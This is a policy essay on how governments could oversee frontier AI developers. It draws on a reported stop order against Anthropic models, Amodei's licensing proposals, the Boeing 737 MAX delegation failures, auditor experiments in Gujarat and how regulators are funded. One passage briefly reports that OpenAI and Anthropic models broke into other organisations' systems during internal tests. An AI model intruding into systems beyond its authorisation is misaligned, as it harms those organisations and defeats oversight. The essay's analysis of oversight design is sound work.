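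The order made the company change its product in less than three weeks, while NHTSA needed 28 months to get a recall from Tesla. But a stop order can be expensive. Eighteen days without any sales would cost the hypothetical $30 billion developer about $1.5 billion in revenue, well over the maximum EU fine. Anthropic did not lose all its sales, because its other models stayed available.

It is much harder to tell whether the order made anyone safer. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or the standard Anthropic had to meet. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. If other models did have them, the government removed one company's models and left others with the same weaknesses on the market. Some people suspected it had singled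 Anthropic out because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Without published reasons, neither the administration's critics nor its defenders could show they were right.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department often sends private letters to stop exports of particular goods, such as chips for China. But it had never treated an AI model itself as needing an export licence, and it had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown thought that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fears, but knew of no precedent for requiring a licence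 for every foreigner in the world.

The administration got changes from OpenAI without a formal order. In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, the Miami Herald reports. He added that OpenAI did not want to release models this way in the long run. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He praised the government's technical abilities but did not say what had changed.

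OpenAI probably agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the company had been working with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. A White House official later denied that OpenAI had needed any approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and if it needed none, it had no decision to appeal.

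The government could have acted just as fast with a proper procedure. A British inspector can ban a dangerous activity immediately, but has to put the order in writing, say what the danger is and give reasons, and the employer can appeal to a tribunal. In June 2026 Anthropic had no such tribunal to appeal to and no published test to pass, so it had to negotiate with whichever officials had influence at the time. Other developers learned that the government might remove a model within hours, but not which faults would make it do so. They therefore had more reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to fix any particular fault.

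### Amodei's proposals

Two days before the order, Anthropic's own chief executive, Amodei, had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should go through compulsory testing, much as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Either a public agency or private organisations supervised by the government could do the testing. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay doesn't explain how this would work.

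Consistent with this, Anthropic responded to the export controls by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles, including limits on how fast AI can help build its successors. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a new model was much more capable than the last, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

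A power to block training would close a gap in most existing AI laws, which mainly apply when a model reaches the public. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, so an order that only prevented a public release could have come too late. But blocking training requires a regulator to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. NHTSA had crashed cars as evidence, while an AI regulator would have to rely on forecasts, earlier models and early results from the training run.

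Amodei's proposal would also move some of the burden of proof to the developer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the government would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISSI could set the levels, but doesn't propose any. Until someone sets them, we can't know how many new models the law would block.

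Zvi supports most of the plan but doubts that its tests and risk reports would force companies to change much. The leading developers already test their models and hire outsiders to do so, and a company could get around a reporting rule by writing a report that complied only with its wording. Under this plan, as under Article 93, much would depend on whether the agency had staff who could recognise such a report and superiors who would act on what the staff told them.

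### Delay

The most common objection to strong powers is that they cause delays, and critics usually point to nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complaining that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order required the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, limit the fees it could charge if it took longer, and reconsider its strict assumptions about low doses of radiation.

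Licensing explains only part of this record. The two reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission took about four years to license them, but the owners then took more than a decade to finish them, and the cost rose to over $30 billion. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged companies from building. Supporters of reform can reasonably reply that strict rules also make construction more expensive, and that nobody can count the reactors companies never proposed.

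In January 2022, after nearly two years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. The commission never decided whether the reactor was safe. One could blame the commission for taking two years to reach no conclusion, or Oklo for not answering its questions.

The commission can work faster. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a new type of reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Even that would be far too slow for AI, because a developer could replace the model several times before the review ended.

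Even a short delay can be expensive. Suppose that ten developers each release four important models a year, and that a review delays each model by a month, which costs the company and its users $300 million. The delays would cost $12 billion a year in total. If the reviews are meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, they have to lower its yearly probability by 1.2 percentage points to be worth the delay. One-week reviews would cost about a quarter as much and would need to lower the probability by only 0.3 points, but testers would also find less in a week. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a catastrophe could be far worse than $1 trillion will accept much longer reviews.

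More staff can shorten a review, up to a point. The consequence of a missed deadline also matters. Under the law Kelsey worked under, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, so an overworked reviewer could let a dangerous one through. If AI developers had to wait for approval instead, an understaffed body could delay every model, including the safe ones. A government that wants a small body to approve models has to accept one of these risks or give it more staff.

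Amodei takes the objection seriously in other fields. In the June essay, he complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail, and he warns that AI could overwhelm the system with new candidates. A model-testing agency could develop the same habits, because officials get blamed for approving dangerous products but seldom for delaying useful ones.

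### Arbitrary decisions and capture

Officials with the power to block models could also use it against companies they dislike. In the spring of 2026, before the export controls, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos. Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, cites policy analyst Neil Chilson's argument that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with good connections. Zvi adds that companies cannot plan around them and that they invite corruption.

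This is a stronger argument for writing the power into law than for not having it. In June 2026, the United States had no law for blocking dangerous models, but the government blocked two anyway. A law could require written reasons, apply the same test to every developer, and make an order expire unless officials renewed it. It could also let developers appeal to people who understand the evidence and can rule within days or weeks. Chevron's dispute over its stairs took almost five years to reach a final ruling, which would be too slow to help an AI developer.

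Other critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would protect them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that big firms can pay for compliance and influence the standards more easily than new competitors can. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation as soon as Amodei's June essay appeared.

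This suspicion has good historical grounds. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978. The system benefited existing airlines, and passengers paid higher fares because of it.

Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would not have to comply, which answers part of the objection. A start-up that did reach the frontier would still face standards that its larger rivals had helped write, and a limit on new capabilities could protect whichever company was already ahead. But the same limit would stop the leader first, and Anthropic has already lost two of its models for 18 days because of a government order. The company's motives are probably mixed, and they don't determine whether the policy is good.

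The law can make an agency harder for the largest companies to exploit by limiting what the agency decides. The Civil Aeronautics Board could reject an airline because existing ones already served a route well enough, while the FAA could consider only whether the airline was safe. Congress abolished the board at the end of 1984 but kept the FAA. New airlines entered the industry, and inspectors could still ground their aircraft. An AI agency would be similarly harder to exploit if it could block a model for being dangerous but had no say in how many developers the market needed.

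## Can companies or private auditors do the checking?

Companies and private auditors can do much of the checking, but a public body still needs experts who can judge their work and the power to act on what they find. This is a problem for regulators that delegate because they have too few experts.

Aviation regulators delegate checks to manufacturers because they have too few staff and because a manufacturer's engineers know an aircraft better than officials do. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities do the same. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than 10 million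 flights a year, so delegated checking is compatible with an excellent safety record. But the FAA also relied on delegated checking when it approved the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as delegates to check manufacturers' work on its behalf. The manufacturer often paid them, but they dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that lets an approved manufacturer choose and manage its own unit of delegates. Boeing's managers then stood between the delegates and the FAA, partly so that FAA specialists would have fewer questions to answer. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer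 existed.

Boeing had about 1,500 delegates when international regulators reviewed the MAX's certification in 2019. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, or one for every 33 delegates. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The Columbian reported that a later audit counted 47 staff, which hardly changes the ratio.

The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and handle anything new or safety-critical itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, but later delegated those too. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

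### What the delegates knew

Boeing's delegates had enough skill and access to see signs of the danger. The House committee found that in 2016 one of them asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement, and nobody told the FAA about the question. Several delegates also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The delegates didn't report the test to the FAA because no rule required them to.

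In 2017 another delegate knew that a cockpit warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX aircraft, and again the FAA did not hear of it. The FAA later took no action against the delegates because they had followed their approved process, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House inquiry.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In an FAA survey, one employee wrote, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered, so the survey may overstate how unhappy they were. But the House committee also found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cables and lightning protection. Hiring more engineers would not have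 helped if their managers ignored them.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of the certification process. But the international regulators, whose review the FAA had commissioned, agreed with the House committee about delegation and staffing, concluding that the FAA had delegated so much that it could not judge MCAS for itself and might have had too few engineers for the work it kept.

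Government auditors had criticised the programme since 2011. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites an audit that found one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing delegates but reviewed the work of nine of them in fiscal 2014. The FAA had also left its Boeing office out of the model it used to decide how many staff it needed.

### Reform, another accident and renewed delegation

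Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the specific problems that arose with MCAS. It requires the FAA to individually approve new delegates at aircraft manufacturers, protects delegates' right to talk directly to FAA staff, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating certain safety findings.

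The Act also raised the penalties for pressuring delegates. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two earlier cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That was negligible next to the company's gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018. AIN (2021) reported that, two months after the Act passed, auditors found that the programme still let delegates hold conflicting duties and that interference with them "remains a concern".

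Another weakness is that a regulator that does the final check itself can still miss mistakes made earlier in production. In January 2024, a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9. Boeing workers had removed the panel to repair some rivets, then put it back without four bolts. The FAA had taken over the final safety check of every new MAX in 2019, so its own staff had cleared this aircraft to fly. But by then the cabin wall covered the panel, and they couldn't see that the bolts were missing.

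The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The order was useful because it gave Boeing a strong financial reason to improve its factories while letting airlines keep flying the aircraft they had. By summer 2026 the limit had risen to 47 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), an increase of 108 aircraft a year, each worth tens of millions of dollars. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a new model until its developer has corrected a fault.

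Extra attention after the accident did not guarantee good oversight. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general called the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The FAA was not using data to choose what to audit, and its audits were not designed to assess production as a whole. Congress, the FAA and the inspector general's office had also received new complaints of undue pressure on Boeing's production staff (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024).

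The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. From September 2025, the two alternated weeks issuing the certificates that clear each new 737 MAX or 787 to fly. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026. Testing delegation alongside direct checking was much better than simply trusting Boeing. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and the comparison could not reveal faults that both missed.

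FAA inspectors can now spend more time on the earlier stages of production, where someone might have noticed the missing bolts. The FAA has also kept more of the work on new designs, which is closer to the original idea of delegating routine checks and keeping the difficult ones. When it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical systems.

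Government checks can fail too, because direct testing is independent only if officials control the test. When the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

### The auditor experiment in India

Companies often choose and pay their outside auditors, so these auditors may be less independent than they seem. The Indian state of Gujarat began using this arrangement for its more polluting factories in 1996. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false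 reports.

In practice, factories could buy good results. They paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 factories, randomly assigning about half to it and leaving the rest under the old one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

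Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the most accurate auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate about $700.

The colleges also remeasured some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% were over the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limits. The new system cut this to about 5%.

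The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. If the regulator had lacked the authority to do this, the auditors might have become more honest without the factories polluting any less.

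Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent people. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor whom factories could hire again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

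The same regulator had achieved little with extra random inspections, so better information from auditors seems to have done more than extra visits from officials. The regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

### Who would audit AI developers

None of the main American plans for private AI audits includes all the features that worked in Gujarat. Some details are still undecided, and for those the table gives the most likely arrangement.

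| Plan | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | Probably the developer, from licensed organisations | Probably the developer | CAISSI | The developer, which may reject the advice |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | State officials, if they have the expertise | The developer, and the state if it finds a violation |
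| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The developer's board |
| FINRA-style body | The body would do the reviews itself | AI companies together, in one version | A federal agency, possibly the SEC | The body, if Congress gives it the power |

The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISSI license and supervise "independent verification organizations", which would audit developers' models. Transformer reports that frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISSI could presumably take away a careless auditor's licence. Gujarat had the same power under its old system, but auditors there still falsified readings because hardly anyone checked them. Licensing only improves auditors' work if the licensing body regularly repeats some of that work.

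Illinois's annual audits start in 2028, a year after its law takes effect, so the state has time to decide how to judge the auditors. It could use that year to list qualified auditors and hire a few people to recheck their work. Finding enough auditors could be difficult. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that even California, whose approach Illinois followed, needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

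An annual audit could also come too late, because a developer that releases four important models a year might have replaced three of them before the auditor arrived. Illinois may therefore learn more from audits of a developer's testing and security procedures, which should last longer than any one model.

The White House Accord leaves the findings with the developer's own board. This may help directors who want to know about problems, but it does little to protect the public if they don't.

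The fourth plan would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA collects fees from the brokerage firms it supervises, writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

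Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July 2026. AI companies would pay for a body whose independent experts would test models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but their models would later have to pass before being released in the United States. Later that week, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC, but officials had not decided how to fund it or what the SEC would do. The September Accord did not create such a body.

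A FINRA-style body would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because a developer could not choose a lenient auditor. But developers could still jointly press for easier tests. The Gujarat experiment did not test this risk, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former government AI officials and a colleague propose a partial solution. AI companies would help pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what counts as safe. They also point out that FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, though the public members' interests may shift over time. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a major target for spies, so it would need much better security than a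 stockbrokers' regulator.

FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his investment fraud. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite several tips, so the case does not clearly favor public inspectors.

### Are private auditors worth the risk?

Private auditors' greatest advantage is that they can hire people governments cannot, because they can offer higher salaries and don't have to wait for a legislature to fund new posts. Some already have valuable experience, such as the METR evaluator who found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield, a law professor, propose a market in which governments set safety goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. They expect this market to attract investment in better testing methods and encourage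 safety experts to leave AI companies and start regulatory firms.

They also warn that such a market may not work with only two or three developers. Even ten might be too few. If four auditors shared ten developers equally, each would average two and a half clients, and losing one would cost it 40% of its audit income. A Gujarat audit team with the maximum of 15 factories would lose about 7% if one left. An AI auditor paid by its clients would therefore have a much stronger reason to please them than the Gujarat auditors who falsified readings.

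Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when clients pay and regulators barely supervise. Companies that sell bonds pay these agencies to rate how risky the bonds are, and many American financial rules relied on the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to large numbers of mortgage investments that later collapsed. A 2006 law had prohibited the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Clark and Hadfield also argue that so many rules depended on two dominant agencies that regulators could not credibly threaten to revoke the agencies' approval. Officials might similarly hesitate to revoke an AI auditor's licence if only three organisations were licensed to audit frontier models.

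Europe had a similar failure with medical devices. For more than a decade, a German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP used cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported ruptured implants. Without surprise visits, more skilled certifiers might also have missed it.

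Delegation also saves regulators less work in AI than in an industry with thousands of products, such as radio devices. Supervising five private auditors would not be much easier than supervising ten AI developers. This fits with Stein and colleagues' finding that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in concentrated industries.

### How many public staff supervision takes

Suppose ten developers each have six private auditors, as many as METR has at Anthropic. At the FAA's ratio for Boeing, fewer than two officials would supervise all 60. If the government instead repeated a fifth of the auditors' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat, it would need about 12 people with similar skills. It might need another 14 to license auditors, write standards, investigate complaints and take action against developers, for a total of 26.

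At $350,000 each, they would cost about $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISSI's current appropriation. If the government did the audits itself, it would need the 60 auditors and perhaps ten of the other 14 staff, who would cost about $25 million a year. Private auditing would save the government around $15 million a year, a trivial amount in an industry this large. These staff numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the difficulty of hiring experts is a much better reason to use private auditors than saving money.

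It would also be safer for officials to repeat a fifth of the tests within every AI audit report than to recheck a fifth of the reports. If a Gujarat auditor falsified 15 readings and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck was about 96%. But an AI auditor might write only two reports a year. If both were false and officials rechecked a fifth of all reports, there would be a 64% chance that they checked neither.

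AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution readings in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, and an official can run the same test on it later. Developers would have to keep these copies, and auditors would have to keep full records of their tests. Repeating tests would not work as well for checking judgements, such as whether a company's staff take safety warnings seriously. For those, an official would have to repeat some of the auditor's interviews.

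The supervising body could also give auditors a model with a hidden fault and see whether they find and report it. This would test both their skill and their honesty without waiting for a real fault to turn up. But someone in the government would have to know enough about AI to plant a fault that a good auditor should find.

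## How can a regulator pay for experts and stay independent?

A regulator can take its funding from the companies it supervises and still judge them fairly, as long as the companies cannot attach conditions to how it spends the money or how fast it works. Paying experts enough is harder, because most government AI testers earn less than half of what an ordinary software engineer earns at a leading AI company. Protecting the regulator from politicians is harder still. In 2026 the American testing centre lost two directors and its officials began reporting to the White House, and a bigger budget would not have prevented either.

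### Three sources of money

The simplest way to fund a regulator is for the legislature to vote it money every year. The regulator then doesn't rely on the companies for money, but it depends on politicians who may have other priorities. CAISSI received the same $10 million three years in a row while the models it tests became far more capable. Annual funding also makes it hard for an agency to offer two-year jobs, because it cannot count on next year's money.

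The US nuclear regulator instead bills companies by the hour for reviews and inspections, and charges every licence holder an annual fee. The law requires it to recover about 100% of its budget this way, apart from certain excluded activities, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5 million and the exclusions at just over $152 million, which leaves about $819 million for the industry to pay.

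These fees save taxpayers money, but they don't free the commission from political influence. Congress still decides how much it may spend, and the president has influenced what it charges. Under the reform order that Trump signed in May 2025, the commission introduced fixed caps on its fees for licensing work. A cap gives applicants certainty about what they will pay, but if a difficult review takes more hours than the cap covers, the commission has to find the money elsewhere or do less checking.

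Hourly billing has the advantage that a company with a poor application pays for the extra work it causes. The commission's rate for 2026 is $337 an hour, or $154 for some work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. At the full rate, a 10,000-hour review would cost $3.37 million. But hourly fees would suit only part of an AI body's work, because it needs specialists in biological weapons even in months when no developer submits a model.

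A levy set by law can pay for this standing expertise. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. It bases each company's share on the average monthly users of its services, and the law caps the fee at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The fee does not depend on what investigators find, so the Commission has no financial reason to be lenient or harsh.

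Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what they owed for 2023. The judges accepted that the companies had to pay, but objected that the Commission had set out its method in decisions addressed to individual companies. The law required a delegated act, which is a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* reports that the Commission could keep the money while it corrected this, and that it called the correction "purely formal". A government that wants a levy on AI developers could avoid the same lawsuit by putting the formula in the law itself.

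The companies also complained that a levy tied to profit lets loss-making platforms with many users pay nothing. This would matter even more in AI, where a developer can be at the frontier for years while losing money. A levy on revenue would avoid the problem. If frontier developers together had $100 billion in annual revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times what Congress gives CAISI. The EU AI Act has no such levy, so the EU AI Office has to compete for money with everything else in the Commission's budget.

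### What fees did to drug reviews

The best evidence on whether industry money changes a regulator's decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the 1980s patients and drug companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve new drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies paid fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency agreed to make 90% of its decisions by set deadlines. It had six months for the most important drugs and 12 for the others, which Congress later cut to 10. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

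Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. Reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 staff the FDA added. If staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would have continued to take about 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The amount of funding mattered much more than its source, and reviews started getting faster several years before companies began paying fees. Taxpayer funding could therefore probably have sped up reviews just as much. However, the study measured only the speed of the FDA's work and didn't assess its quality.

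The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. Once the deadlines applied, an important drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, its chances had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such rush before the deadlines were introduced.

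The same paper followed 337 drugs from the deadline era. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a severe new safety warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that reviewers had less time for the final stage, when they settle the label warnings and the risk management plan.

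Economists at the FDA disputed the safety findings. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings after they criticised an earlier version of the research. He published new figures showing that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data after correcting errors and allowing for other possible causes, and found no statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the errors were real. The rush to approve drugs before deadlines is well established. It plausibly causes harm, but this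 hasn't been proven.

Companies also influenced what the FDA could do with their money. The National Academies found that the first two fee agreements, covering 1992 to 2002, did not allow the agency to spend any of it on monitoring drugs already on sale, and that the third allowed only a little. The FDA therefore grew mainly in the area where companies wanted faster service. Wolfe (2014), a longtime critic of the fees at the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the money affected drug approvals, and that the changes in law and attitudes that came with the fees and their renewal every five years probably did too.

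An AI oversight body could develop in the same lopsided way. If developers paid for quick reviews before release, it might have many people to clear new models and hardly anyone to investigate incidents afterwards. The law could prevent this by letting the body spend its fees on any part of its job, and by not making its income depend on meeting deadlines.

### What experts earn

Fee income does not solve the pay problem if civil service rules limit salaries. A nuclear reviewer who bills 1,500 hours a year at $337 an hour brings in about $505,000, but this also pays for overheads, and the reviewer earns far less. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reports that software engineers at AI companies earn a median of over $500,000. The table compares government pay with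 that figure.

| Employer | Annual pay | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, below senior leaders | Up to £145,000, or about $195,000 | 39% |
| EU AI Office, posts advertised in 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000 | 11% to 24% |
| US government, ordinary pay scale, 2025 | Up to $195,200 | 39% |
| US government, highest pay scale, 2025 | Up to $250,600 | 50% |

EU officials pay very little tax, so the pay gap between them and AI company staff is smaller after tax than before. For the best researchers, the gap between regulators and companies is much larger everywhere, because some AI companies have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

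AISI's top salary is almost the same as the cap on ordinary American federal pay, so salaries alone cannot explain why AISI has several times as many specialists as CAISI. AISI has money for more posts, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its founders also kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the aim was to create "great startups within government" (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

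The EU AI Office has fewer of these advantages. Its staff must be EU citizens, it faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed about nine months earlier. It has since filled the adviser's job. The office has attracted some strong people, including one from Google and one from AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025.

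American agencies can bypass some of the normal hiring rules. Until 2028 they can hire AI specialists directly, without the formal ranking of candidates that slows most federal recruitment. They can pay bonuses, although total pay usually cannot exceed $250,600. They can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" at higher rates, and Mahmood proposes a similar programme for up to 20 AI experts per agency. The 15 special posts in H.R. 9363 would serve the same purpose for the testing centre. Filling them at $250,600 each would cost $3.8 million, more than a third of the centre's present appropriation.

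### Short tours of duty

Governments can also ask people to accept low pay for a year or two. Some AISI staff call their jobs a "tour of duty", The New York Times reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that he wants CAISSI to recruit on the same basis, according to FedScoop. Many people seem interested in such jobs. The US Tech Force places 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the programme in its first month.

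Short stays use up a lot of a small team's time, though. A centre with 40 specialists who each stay two years has to replace 20 every year. If each newcomer needs four months to learn the job, the centre loses a sixth of its capacity to training. It may also lose the only person who remembers how a developer explained a fault in an earlier model. Keeping some permanent staff while others rotate could preserve that knowledge.

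People on a short tour will also soon need another job, and the obvious employers are the companies they test, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2008, an American offshore-drilling inspector inspected four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it, and he reported no violations on any of them.

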